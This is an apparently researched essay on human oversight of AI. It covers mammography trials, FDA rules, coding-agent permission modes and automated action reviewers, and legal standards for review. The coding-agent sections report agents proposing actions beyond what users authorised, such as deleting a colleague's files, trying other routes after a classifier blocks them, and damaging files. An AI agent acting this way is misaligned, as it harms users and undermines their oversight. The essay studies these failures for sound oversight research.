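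*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, compares two ways of reading mammograms. In one group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, about nine-tenths of the total, and two read those that scored 10. In the other group, radiologists read every mammogram twice without AI. A person therefore looked at every image in both groups.

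The rules addressed some of the problems seen in the laboratory. Radiologists first read each image without the AI's marks on suspicious areas, then with them. But they could see the overall risk score from the start, so the first reading wasn't fully independent. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

The researchers also decided in advance how much worse the results could be before they would reject the procedure. After 80,000 women had enrolled, the procedure had to be finding more than three cancers per 1,000 women. Screening normally found five, Healthcare in Europe reported, so this first limit was lenient enough to allow detection to fall by almost 40 per cent. Detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it.

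The main test concerned interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. The researchers would accept at most 20 per cent more of these than with standard reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the result for nearly 106,000 women. The table adds workload figures from EMJ's *AI Boosts Cancer Detection in Swedish Mammography Trial* and detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

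| | Two readers, no AI | AI chooses one or two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44 per cent less reading, and the new procedure passed its main test. The lower rate of interval cancers could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, and an 18 per cent increase is only just within the limit. The increase in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance, but sensitivity also rises when screening finds slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed anyone. The expert panel thinks this is not the main explanation,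 because most of the additional cancers were invasive, though small and not yet in the lymph nodes.

The trial did not measure how often radiologists followed a misleading risk score. But a cancer they dismissed because the AI gave it a low risk score would often have appeared later as an interval cancer. The results therefore include much of the harm from automation bias as well as the benefit of the AI's help, while a laboratory experiment like Dratsch's cannot capture both.

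Loss of skill could have distorted the comparison in the AI's favour. The same 16 radiologists read mammograms for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. If working with AI had made them worse at reading without it, as the Polish study suggests can happen in colonoscopy, they would have detected fewer cancers in the comparison group. There is no sign of this, since detection in that group stayed at the programme's usual five per 1,000. But the radiologists also kept practising without AI because the die regularly assigned them to the comparison group. Radiologists at a clinic that uses AI for every mammogram would lose that practice, and the trial cannot show how well they would read after ten years.

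Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, called it "a rather low bar to get started", because in principle a region only has to connect the software to its existing systems. Maintaining the conditions under which the method worked is harder. All the trial's readings took place at one unit, with one AI product and one make of mammography machine. If a short-staffed clinic later let a newcomer read alone, or let radiologists look at the AI's marks first, the software would still run, but the trial would no longer be good evidence that the procedure was safe.

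### How hospitals set local rules

Many hospitals that use predictive models have not tested the models' accuracy on their own patients, which was the first part of what the Swedish researchers did. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2023 survey data in *Health Affairs* (2025) and found that 65 per cent of American hospitals used predictive models, and 61 per cent of those had tested them this way. Even a hospital that has confirmed a model's accuracy may not know how often its doctors notice when the model is wrong.

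Professional societies have given hospitals more warnings than figures about AI in imaging. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 joint statement by five radiology societies, warns that automation bias can weaken image readers' oversight, but also that some readers wrongly reject good advice. A local rule that only tells staff to be more sceptical could therefore reduce the first kind of error while increasing the second. The evidence for ultrasound rules is even weaker, since *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* acknowledges that nobody has yet tested sonographers with deliberately wrong suggestions during live scans.

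Feedback on an AI tool's errors might help staff judge when to trust it. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* recommends that doctors report polyps the AI missed and growths it misclassified, through a process that adds little to their workload. But doctors can report only the errors they notice, so hospitals would also need an independent check, such as a second reading of a random sample.

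The timing of checks is especially important for AI scribes, which draft a medical note from a recording of the consultation. In its 2025 guidance, NHS England expects clinicians to review the draft. A doctor who does so before the next patient comes in can compare the note with a fresh memory of the consultation. After a full day's clinic, the same doctor may be able to judge only whether the note sounds plausible, but the signature will look the same. A local rule about when to review the note might therefore help more than a reminder to review carefully.

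### What the FDA assumes about independent review

In American law, whether software for clinicians needs regulating depends partly on whether they can independently review its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but Congress exempted some decision support software in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the exemption's four conditions, the last of which is that developers must intend the software to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA recommends that developers meet this condition by explaining in plain language how the software works, what data it used, how well it performed in tests and what patient information is missing.

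The FDA doesn't assume that clinicians can always review the reasons for a program's recommendation. It does not exempt software for urgent decisions from regulation as a medical device, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to examine those reasons and automation bias increases under time pressure. Sepsis alarms therefore remain regulated. Software that analyses medical images also remains regulated, under a separate condition. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from test results and smoking history may be exempt, but one that predicts the same trouble within 24 hours is not.

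This distinction is reasonable, but it covers only the urgency of the decision, not the clinician's workload. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA writes that the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to examine the evidence. Yet a clinician in a crowded clinic may have only a minute for a decision that could medically wait until next week. The developer can satisfy the condition by making the information available, whether or not anyone at the hospital has time to read it. In Dratsch's experiment, the radiologists had the image itself, the best possible basis for an independent judgment, but often followed the wrong suggestion.

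The January 2026 version of the guidance also relaxed the FDA's 2022 position that software must offer more than one recommendation to escape regulation. The agency now intends not to enforce the device rules when software gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), an analysis by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, describes the new approach as more hands-off. The change spares doctors from reading implausible alternatives that a developer added only to satisfy the regulator. But without a list to prompt a comparison, a doctor can accept the single answer with one click.

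The FDA cites little evidence on automation bias, although its rule depends heavily on human review. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by another law firm, Cooley, points out that the guidance supports its concern with only one paper, from an aeronautics institute in 2004. Cooley, which advises companies that make such software, sees this as a reason to doubt the FDA's caution about urgent decisions. The mammography experiment suggests instead that the FDA may be too confident about decisions that aren't urgent.

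## What happens when users set their own level of supervision of AI agents?

Programmers who use coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a computer, mostly decide for themselves how much time to spend checking the work, whereas hospitals and insurers largely decide this for clinicians who check AI recommendations. Programmers choose how often the agent must stop for permission and can change this setting mid-task. The companies that make the agents can record these choices across millions of sessions, so there is unusually detailed evidence of how supervision changes with experience. In August 2026 one of these companies, Anthropic, cited its users' habits as a reason to stop asking them to approve most actions.

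### How a coding agent asks permission

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the levels of supervision users can choose in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In manual mode, the program shows the user most actions that would edit a file, run a command or use the internet, and waits for a yes or no before taking each one.

A user who tires of approval prompts can allow whole classes of action, for example by clicking "don't ask again" or by writing a rule. Such rules can be much broader than they look. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program, and a Python program can do almost anything the user could. A bypass mode removes nearly all prompts.

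The user can also leave the decision to auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. File edits inside the project skip the classifier because the user can inspect them later. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program resumes asking the user.

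A user in manual mode is in the loop. In auto or bypass mode, a user who watches the screen is on the loop, and a user who is asleep is out of the loop.

### Less oversight, or another kind?

Auto mode did not yet exist when Anthropic collected the data for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

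Anthropic thinks that people who auto-approve more are checking differently, approving fewer single steps but watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in auto-approval could also mean that people check less as they get used to the agent. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default, so some new users may have been slow to turn off a setting they never wanted. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The figures for auto-approval and interruptions cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

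Whether interruptions can replace approvals depends on what could go wrong. If an agent misunderstands a bug, a user who lets it work for a minute and then corrects it has probably supervised it better than one who approved each step without seeing where the steps led. But an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted a database. Most interruptions seem to be for misunderstandings. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers, 65 per cent said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34 per cent did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

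The survey also gives some reason to doubt that people who approve actions less carefully make up for it in other ways. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they used more safeguards. Developers who reviewed code carefully were often less careful about other actions. Among those who thoroughly reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review, only slightly fewer than the 67 per cent among everyone else. Programmers have a professional standard for reviewing each other's code, which they have done for decades, but they have had perhaps two years to develop one for approving an agent's commands.

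Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful about requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but found that the requests were all similar, and said "after that, I stopped caring". Yet 69.2 per cent of respondents also said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents at work. Both interpretations of Anthropic's data are therefore probably right about some users, and may both be right about the same user.

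### Ninety-seven per cent

Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but only 61 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting a task. The company took the first figure as a sign that many people were approving prompts by reflex.

The 97 per cent figure does not show this by itself, because most of the commands were harmless. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar automated reviewer, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. The reviewer approves about 99 per cent of requests, and OpenAI does not conclude that it has stopped checking them properly.

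The figure for plans is more informative, though it overstates the contrast. A user who rejects a plan in Claude Code picks "No, keep planning" and tells the agent what to change, so many rejections are further instructions. Still, people can't ask for changes to a plan they haven't read. The same users who approve commands with little scrutiny evidently read something when it is readable, comes once per task, and concerns what they want.

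To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

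The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, and the testers would still have had to answer all the prompts.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Habituation is the obvious explanation for the drop, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Habituation during the session can't explain why about five in six testers approved the command near the start. They may have brought a habit of approving commands from their own work, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to a test environment.

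### How the habit became the default

When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, it still described asking users to approve every file write and command as "a safe default" (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). The new mode was for people who would otherwise have switched the approval prompts off. The company's engineers reported that users accepted 93 per cent of prompts, but that auto mode's classifier had missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real work. They wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approved every action carefully.

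By August, users' habits had become an argument for changing the default for everyone. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and that 62 per cent of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. If most users don't really check commands, the default should not be designed around those who do. From 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. In late October the company began extending it to most Claude apps on those plans. Auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, with some exceptions, such as organisations with a special configuration for health data. Users who still use manual mode may see a third option, "Yes, and switch to auto mode", alongside yes and no when asked to approve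 a command.

The new default partly entrenches existing practice, because many users had stopped checking individual actions and the company then built a default under which nobody has to. But the classifier also adds a check that users who approved prompts out of habit had not been making. Auto mode overrides one of their habits by suspending permission rules so broad that the agent could run any code without review. The new default is stricter for users who would have used bypass mode, but those who read every prompt lose a human check unless they switch back.

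The habit did not force Anthropic's decision. OpenAI saw much the same behaviour, including users who allowed every command beginning with "python", and Trębacz and colleagues likewise argued that too many prompts harm security. Yet OpenAI's *Permission modes* still advises starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks. To use automated review in the desktop app, users have to enable it in the settings and then select it themselves.

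OpenAI could keep human approval as the default partly because its agent asks for it less often. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area around the current project, and needs approval only to go beyond it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have required a person's approval. That is still a lot of approvals, and most of the company's own use of the Codex desktop app now goes through automated review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The description is accurate, but the swap matters for human oversight because it replaces a person with an automated reviewer.

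Anthropic's new default will also make later usage data harder to interpret. In February the company noted that its old default pushed new users towards approving each action. The new one pushes them away from doing so, so a rise in unapproved actions after August will be weak evidence of what users prefer.

### Was the comparison fair?

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and prompts limit how much work its customers can hand over. Anthropic reported in August that, at business customers that adopted auto mode, the people who use it submit about 25 per cent more code changes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a company article about customers, reports that the agent also works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic would therefore have had a commercial reason to drop the prompts whatever the safety tests showed. *Enabling independent research*,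 also from Anthropic, acknowledges that the analyses AI labs publish "often answer the lab's questions". These are reasons to look closely at what the company compared, though they don't make the figures wrong.

The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake would not have affected them. Data from real work partly address this limitation. Anthropic used an AI model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

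These users chose their own mode, however, and people seem to choose manual review for their riskiest work. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode and checks each action himself when a session affects live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious accidents even when people review them well.

In evaluating the classifier, Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". That baseline is sensible for choosing a default, since defaults mostly affect people who never change them, but poor for deciding whether human approval can work, because it takes existing prompts and the habits they produced as given.

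Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found much better results with different prompts, which described each action in plain language. Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task.

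Yan's figure can't be compared directly with 13.6 per cent, because the session was short and more than a third of the actions were excessive, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. The experiment still suggests that the testers' score reflects the conditions they worked under as much as any fixed limit on human attention.

### Could better prompts have worked?

A typical approval prompt shows a raw command on a single line. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of existing designs, identifies this as the format that gives people the least information. Even an expert may not be able to judge such a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Weaknesses in user review contributed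 to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those 105, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not made the action's effect clear (a few involved both).

Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether and how an action can be undone, with stronger warnings when it can't. They also argue that companies shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines. Some evidence suggests that better information helps. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of changed code were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action, including destructive commands, without careful review. But cautious people may also inspect more of everything.

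Asking users for approval less often should also help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with every request and finds that a system that asks more often can be less safe than one that asks selectively. A company could combine the two approaches by letting a classifier approve routine actions and sending a person only the doubtful ones, with a clear explanation. In OpenAI's sample, the automated reviewer rejected seven of the 720 requests. A user who saw only those seven would have much more reason to read them.

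Yan's results suggest this may have limited benefit. In another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. They blocked 53.9 per cent of the excessive actions, no better than participants who saw everything. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and did worst, blocking about 40 per cent. They mostly chose "ask me", then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when asked. Prompts still need testing, and Anthropic's published comparison did not include an improved one.

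### Limits that nobody wrote down

The classifier's 89 per cent also depends on the test, which used clearly dangerous commands. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated checks in three products on harder cases. In one case, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files too, and the check approves this because the user never said whose files to delete.

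In the first run, the checks approved between 54 and 93 per cent of actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised. The researchers then put the same actions through the checks again, with and without a sentence stating the limits:

| | Excessive actions approved, limits unstated | Excessive actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, limits unstated | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
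|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The samples are small, with only 24 excessive actions for Claude Code, and a check can hardly enforce a limit it has no information about. A human reviewer has an advantage here, because the person who made the request knows whether it included a colleague's files, provided the prompt makes clear whose files they are. Stating limits at the start may solve most of the problem. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits written into the request, none proposed an excessive action.

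In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Simon Willison accepted that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but noted that the classifier still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He preferred to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

### Reviewing the important changes by hand

Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It argues that combining auto mode with this review is safer than a default under which users must approve every action and do so by reflex. Its evidence supports this for the average user, at least where the danger is obvious from the command.

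If people catch about one dangerous command in seven, as in the planted-command study, manual review is a weak safeguard for the most important changes. Relying on it makes sense only if people review much better when prompts are rare and the stakes are high. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 per cent said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But Wu and colleagues found that developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than others did, for six of the seven types of action. Among those who knew of a past incident or a worrying practice, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of neither.

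Some users keep a stricter rule for work that affects other people. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, runs auto mode for all his own coding and has left an agent working from ten at night until five in the morning. But when an agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he checks each comment before it goes out. An engineering manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so their examples don't show how common such rules are.

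The October change extended the new default well beyond programmers. Anthropic notes that the August data apply only to Claude Code, and in February it explained that coding is a favourable case because people can test software, compare versions and review it before release. When an assistant sends an email or makes a purchase, the user may have nothing to review until the message has arrived or the money has been spent.

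## When does law adopt a habit, and when does it reject it?

Anthropic made its users' habit the default in Claude Code by changing a setting. Judges, legislators and governments can also give a habit official force, but they can instead leave it alone or decide that a whole trade has been doing the job badly. Much depends on the field of law, because common practice sets the standard in some fields and is only one piece of evidence in others.

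### Custom in negligence cases

A person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. Defendants often answer that they did what everyone in their trade does. In American law this is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't decisive. The best-known authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision by a federal appeals court in New York. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast met a gale, and the barges sank. Radio broadcasts had forecast bad weather, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand still found against the tugs' owner. He wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment.

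An insurer sued for spending only twenty seconds on each review could likewise show that its competitors do the same. That evidence would be relevant, because longer reviews may be impractical if no company manages them. But a court could still find that the whole industry checks too little.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed the comparison as a formula. Omitting a precaution is negligent if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose one AI output in 1,000 is seriously wrong, and two more minutes of review per output would cost $4 and raise the catch rate from 50 to 90 per cent. Over 1,000 outputs, the extra review would cost $4,000 and prevent 0.4 errors on average, or $10,000 for each error prevented. Omitting it would be negligent if the average error did more than $10,000 of harm. So the same short review could be reasonable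 for a $350 blood test and negligent for a chest X-ray. But a court would need the catch rates, and an organisation that has never planted known errors in its queue probably won't have them.

Courts have traditionally deferred more to custom in medicine, where judges and juries lack expertise. In the English case *Bolam* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor was not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepted as proper. The House of Lords added in *Bolitho* (1997) that the practice must also withstand logical analysis. American courts have mostly let professional custom set the standard. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), however, the Supreme Court of Washington State found ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. Few other courts followed that decision.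 In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, approved a text on medical malpractice that gives courts somewhat more freedom to find a customary practice inadequate.

This deference makes it easier for a working habit to become the legal standard. If most radiologists only glanced at images that AI had scored as low-risk, a radiologist who missed a cancer that way could point to competent colleagues who do the same. At present, custom may favour caution. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that, by protecting doctors who follow standard care, the law encourages them to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. That incentive would reverse if following the AI became standard care, because a doctor who overrode the AI would have to justify doing so.

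### Custom and treaties

International law has a stricter test. A practice becomes customary law only if states generally follow it and do so in the belief that the law requires or permits it. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), the International Court of Justice noted that states perform many diplomatic ceremonies almost without exception, but out of courtesy or tradition rather than legal duty. Hart distinguished habits from rules in much the same way. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the court reasoned that when a state breaks a rule but defends itself by claiming an exception, its defense confirms the rule.

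Practice can also change how states read a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters consider later practice that establishes the parties' agreement about what the treaty means. For example, the UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's five permanent members for important decisions, but the Council made a habit of adopting resolutions when a permanent member abstained. It did so openly for years, and the UN's members generally accepted it. In 1971 the International Court of Justice recognized the practice as valid.

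The habits of weapon crews seldom meet the conditions for becoming customary law. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that other states must know of a practice before it can help create custom. Their silence counts as acceptance only if they were able to react and the circumstances called for it. A routine of approving AI-proposed targets in twenty seconds therefore can't become customary law while it stays secret.

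Bode (2023), in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, agrees that the practices surrounding drones and automated weapons fall short of custom. They are not uniform and widespread, states don't consistently say they believe a particular legal rule applies, and some of the practices are hidden. But she argues that these practices still affect what states consider acceptable, because states act within a "normative order" that is wider than the law. It includes the full range of accepted interpretations of legal rules, along with unwritten shared understandings.

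Human control over weapons is especially open to the influence of practice because, as Bode points out, no provision of the law of war expressly requires it. She quotes the legal scholar Christof Heyns, who thought nobody had needed to make the assumption of human control explicit because people had always been the ones using force. Bode describes two ways hidden operating habits could affect the law. They might gradually change how states understand core rules of the law of war, or they might continue alongside those rules, which would stay formally intact but lose importance.

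Bode's example of targeted killing suggests that practice can also unsettle a rule without replacing it. For more than twenty years the United States and Israel have justified such killings with broad interpretations of self-defence. They have not established a general right to kill in this way, and Bode thinks they would be highly unlikely to accept the practice if it became widespread. But states now agree less about what self-defence permits, so a government planning a strike has more legal arguments to choose from.

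On human control, the evidence so far better fits the second of Bode's paths. Many militaries own similar automated air defences, but their crews don't necessarily supervise them in the same way. Official standards differ too. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", while NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove. When states discuss autonomous weapons at the UN, they tend to leave out existing air defences or praise them as models of human control. This praise shows some approval of the crews' habits, but it hasn't changed the written law. To support her claim that the law of war is becoming less important, Bode would need to show that these habits make commanders rely on it less, and she doesn't.

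Practice can enter the law more easily through words such as "feasible" and "reasonable". In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wrote that the standard for weighing civilian harm against military advantage should be that of a "reasonable military commander". A court that applied a similar test to how a commander checked AI-proposed targets would probably want to know how competent commanders normally check them. If they normally take twenty seconds, this could help the defence, even if no state had ever claimed that twenty seconds was lawful.

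### When the reviewer only signs

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on each result. Under guidance that EU regulators endorsed in 2018, such token involvement is not enough, and someone with the authority and competence to change the decision should review it.

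The EU Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case observed that an insufficient score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, perhaps neither company would have had to explain the refusal, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say that it hadn't made the decision.

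Lenders' habit of following the score therefore weakened SCHUFA's defence. The score could count as the decision even if a conscientious loan officer agreed with it nearly every time because it was accurate, so the court did not need to find that the lenders were careless. This avoids the difficulty of judging how careful reviewers are from how often they agree with the score, but it leaves the ruling without a standard for careful review.

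In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. It said that a specialist team investigated such cases and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account permanently. A lower court accepted this explanation in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the human role was much more than symbolic. In the Ola case, the appeal court also held that fraud scores and earnings profiles that affected the allocation of rides were automated decisions. Confirmation by two people, the closest the EU AI Act comes to a numerical standard, would not have satisfied this court without evidence of what those people did.

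Later law has made it easier to check whether the person who signed off on a decision actually reviewed it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a customer refused a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month, the Court of Justice held that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". The act is stricter about what counts as human review, but it also allows more decisions to be made without such review than before, with safeguards.

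The European courts rejected the companies' claim that a person had made the decisions, but they didn't ban automated decisions. Under the GDPR, a company may still automate a decision if, for example, this is necessary for a contract or the person affected has explicitly consented. The company must then let that person contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The regulation doesn't specify how long the human reviewer should spend on the case.

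California's legislators dealt with insurance refusals more directly. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use AI and other software, but only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the patient's medical history and circumstances and what the treating provider recommended. Nobody could plausibly do all this in 1.2 seconds, but the law sets no minimum time. Because the law covers algorithms in general, an insurer can't escape it by arguing that a matching program such as PxDx isn't AI. An insurer might still argue that refusing a claim over mismatched codes is not a decision about medical necessity.

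Arizona's rule, in effect since July 2026, is more specific. A medical director must individually review each refusal based on medical necessity, use independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Both states have changed their rules to stop batch approval. Regulators would have to examine the insurers' logs, and perhaps interview the doctors, to find out whether doctors have changed how they work.

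### From battlefield practice to doctrine

The American military has begun to revise its rules to fit how it already works. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), every regional command was already using Maven in March 2026, when the Pentagon planned to make it a "program of record", a status that brings stable funding. In April, the Pentagon approved a revised joint targeting doctrine, which guides how the services choose and strike targets together. It hasn't published the text, but in June Bloomberg reported on internal documents it had obtained.

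Amoussou (2026) summarises that report in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. Under the existing procedures, a human operator initiates each action, whereas under the new doctrine AI could start some steps while a person supervises. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Bloomberg that the revision had been in progress for several years and drew on lessons from various operations. The doctrine therefore seems to ratify at least some practices that staff had already developed, although its secrecy makes it hard to tell which. The U.S. Air Force has also updated its own targeting publication to match the joint one (*Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter*, 2026).

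*Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article on a software company's website, concludes that the new doctrine ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. The reported wording doesn't support that conclusion. A system that "initiates actions" might only open a file on a vehicle it has detected, and a defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. Wondrasek also reports that the doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. Like the AI Act's duty to keep people aware of automation bias, this warning is weak because it gives nobody more time to check.

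On 5 June, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which told the Pentagon to update its public rule, Directive 3000.09, within 90 days and review it every year after that. The previous update, in 2023, came more than ten years after the first version, and Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that it did not radically change the policy. Annual reviews could correct a bad practice much sooner, but they could also lower the standard a little each year if officials keep adjusting the text to match what units already do.

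Gallego objected a week later that 90 days might not allow enough analysis of the risks to American forces. In his letter, he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that host countries might respond by restricting American bases or flights. An adversary could also manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident. He asked how the revised directive would address mistaken recommendations from decision support systems, in addition to autonomous weapons. The distinction matters because the existing directive is about weapons, while the software used in Iran mostly affects decisions before anyone fires one.

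The deadline for the revision was 3 September. Just Security described the revision as still pending on 24 July. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) covers a 30 November memo about the military's planned headquarters for drones and does not mention a new directive. Neither article establishes whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Without a confirmed revised text, it remains uncertain whether the Pentagon has kept, defined or dropped "appropriate levels of human judgment".

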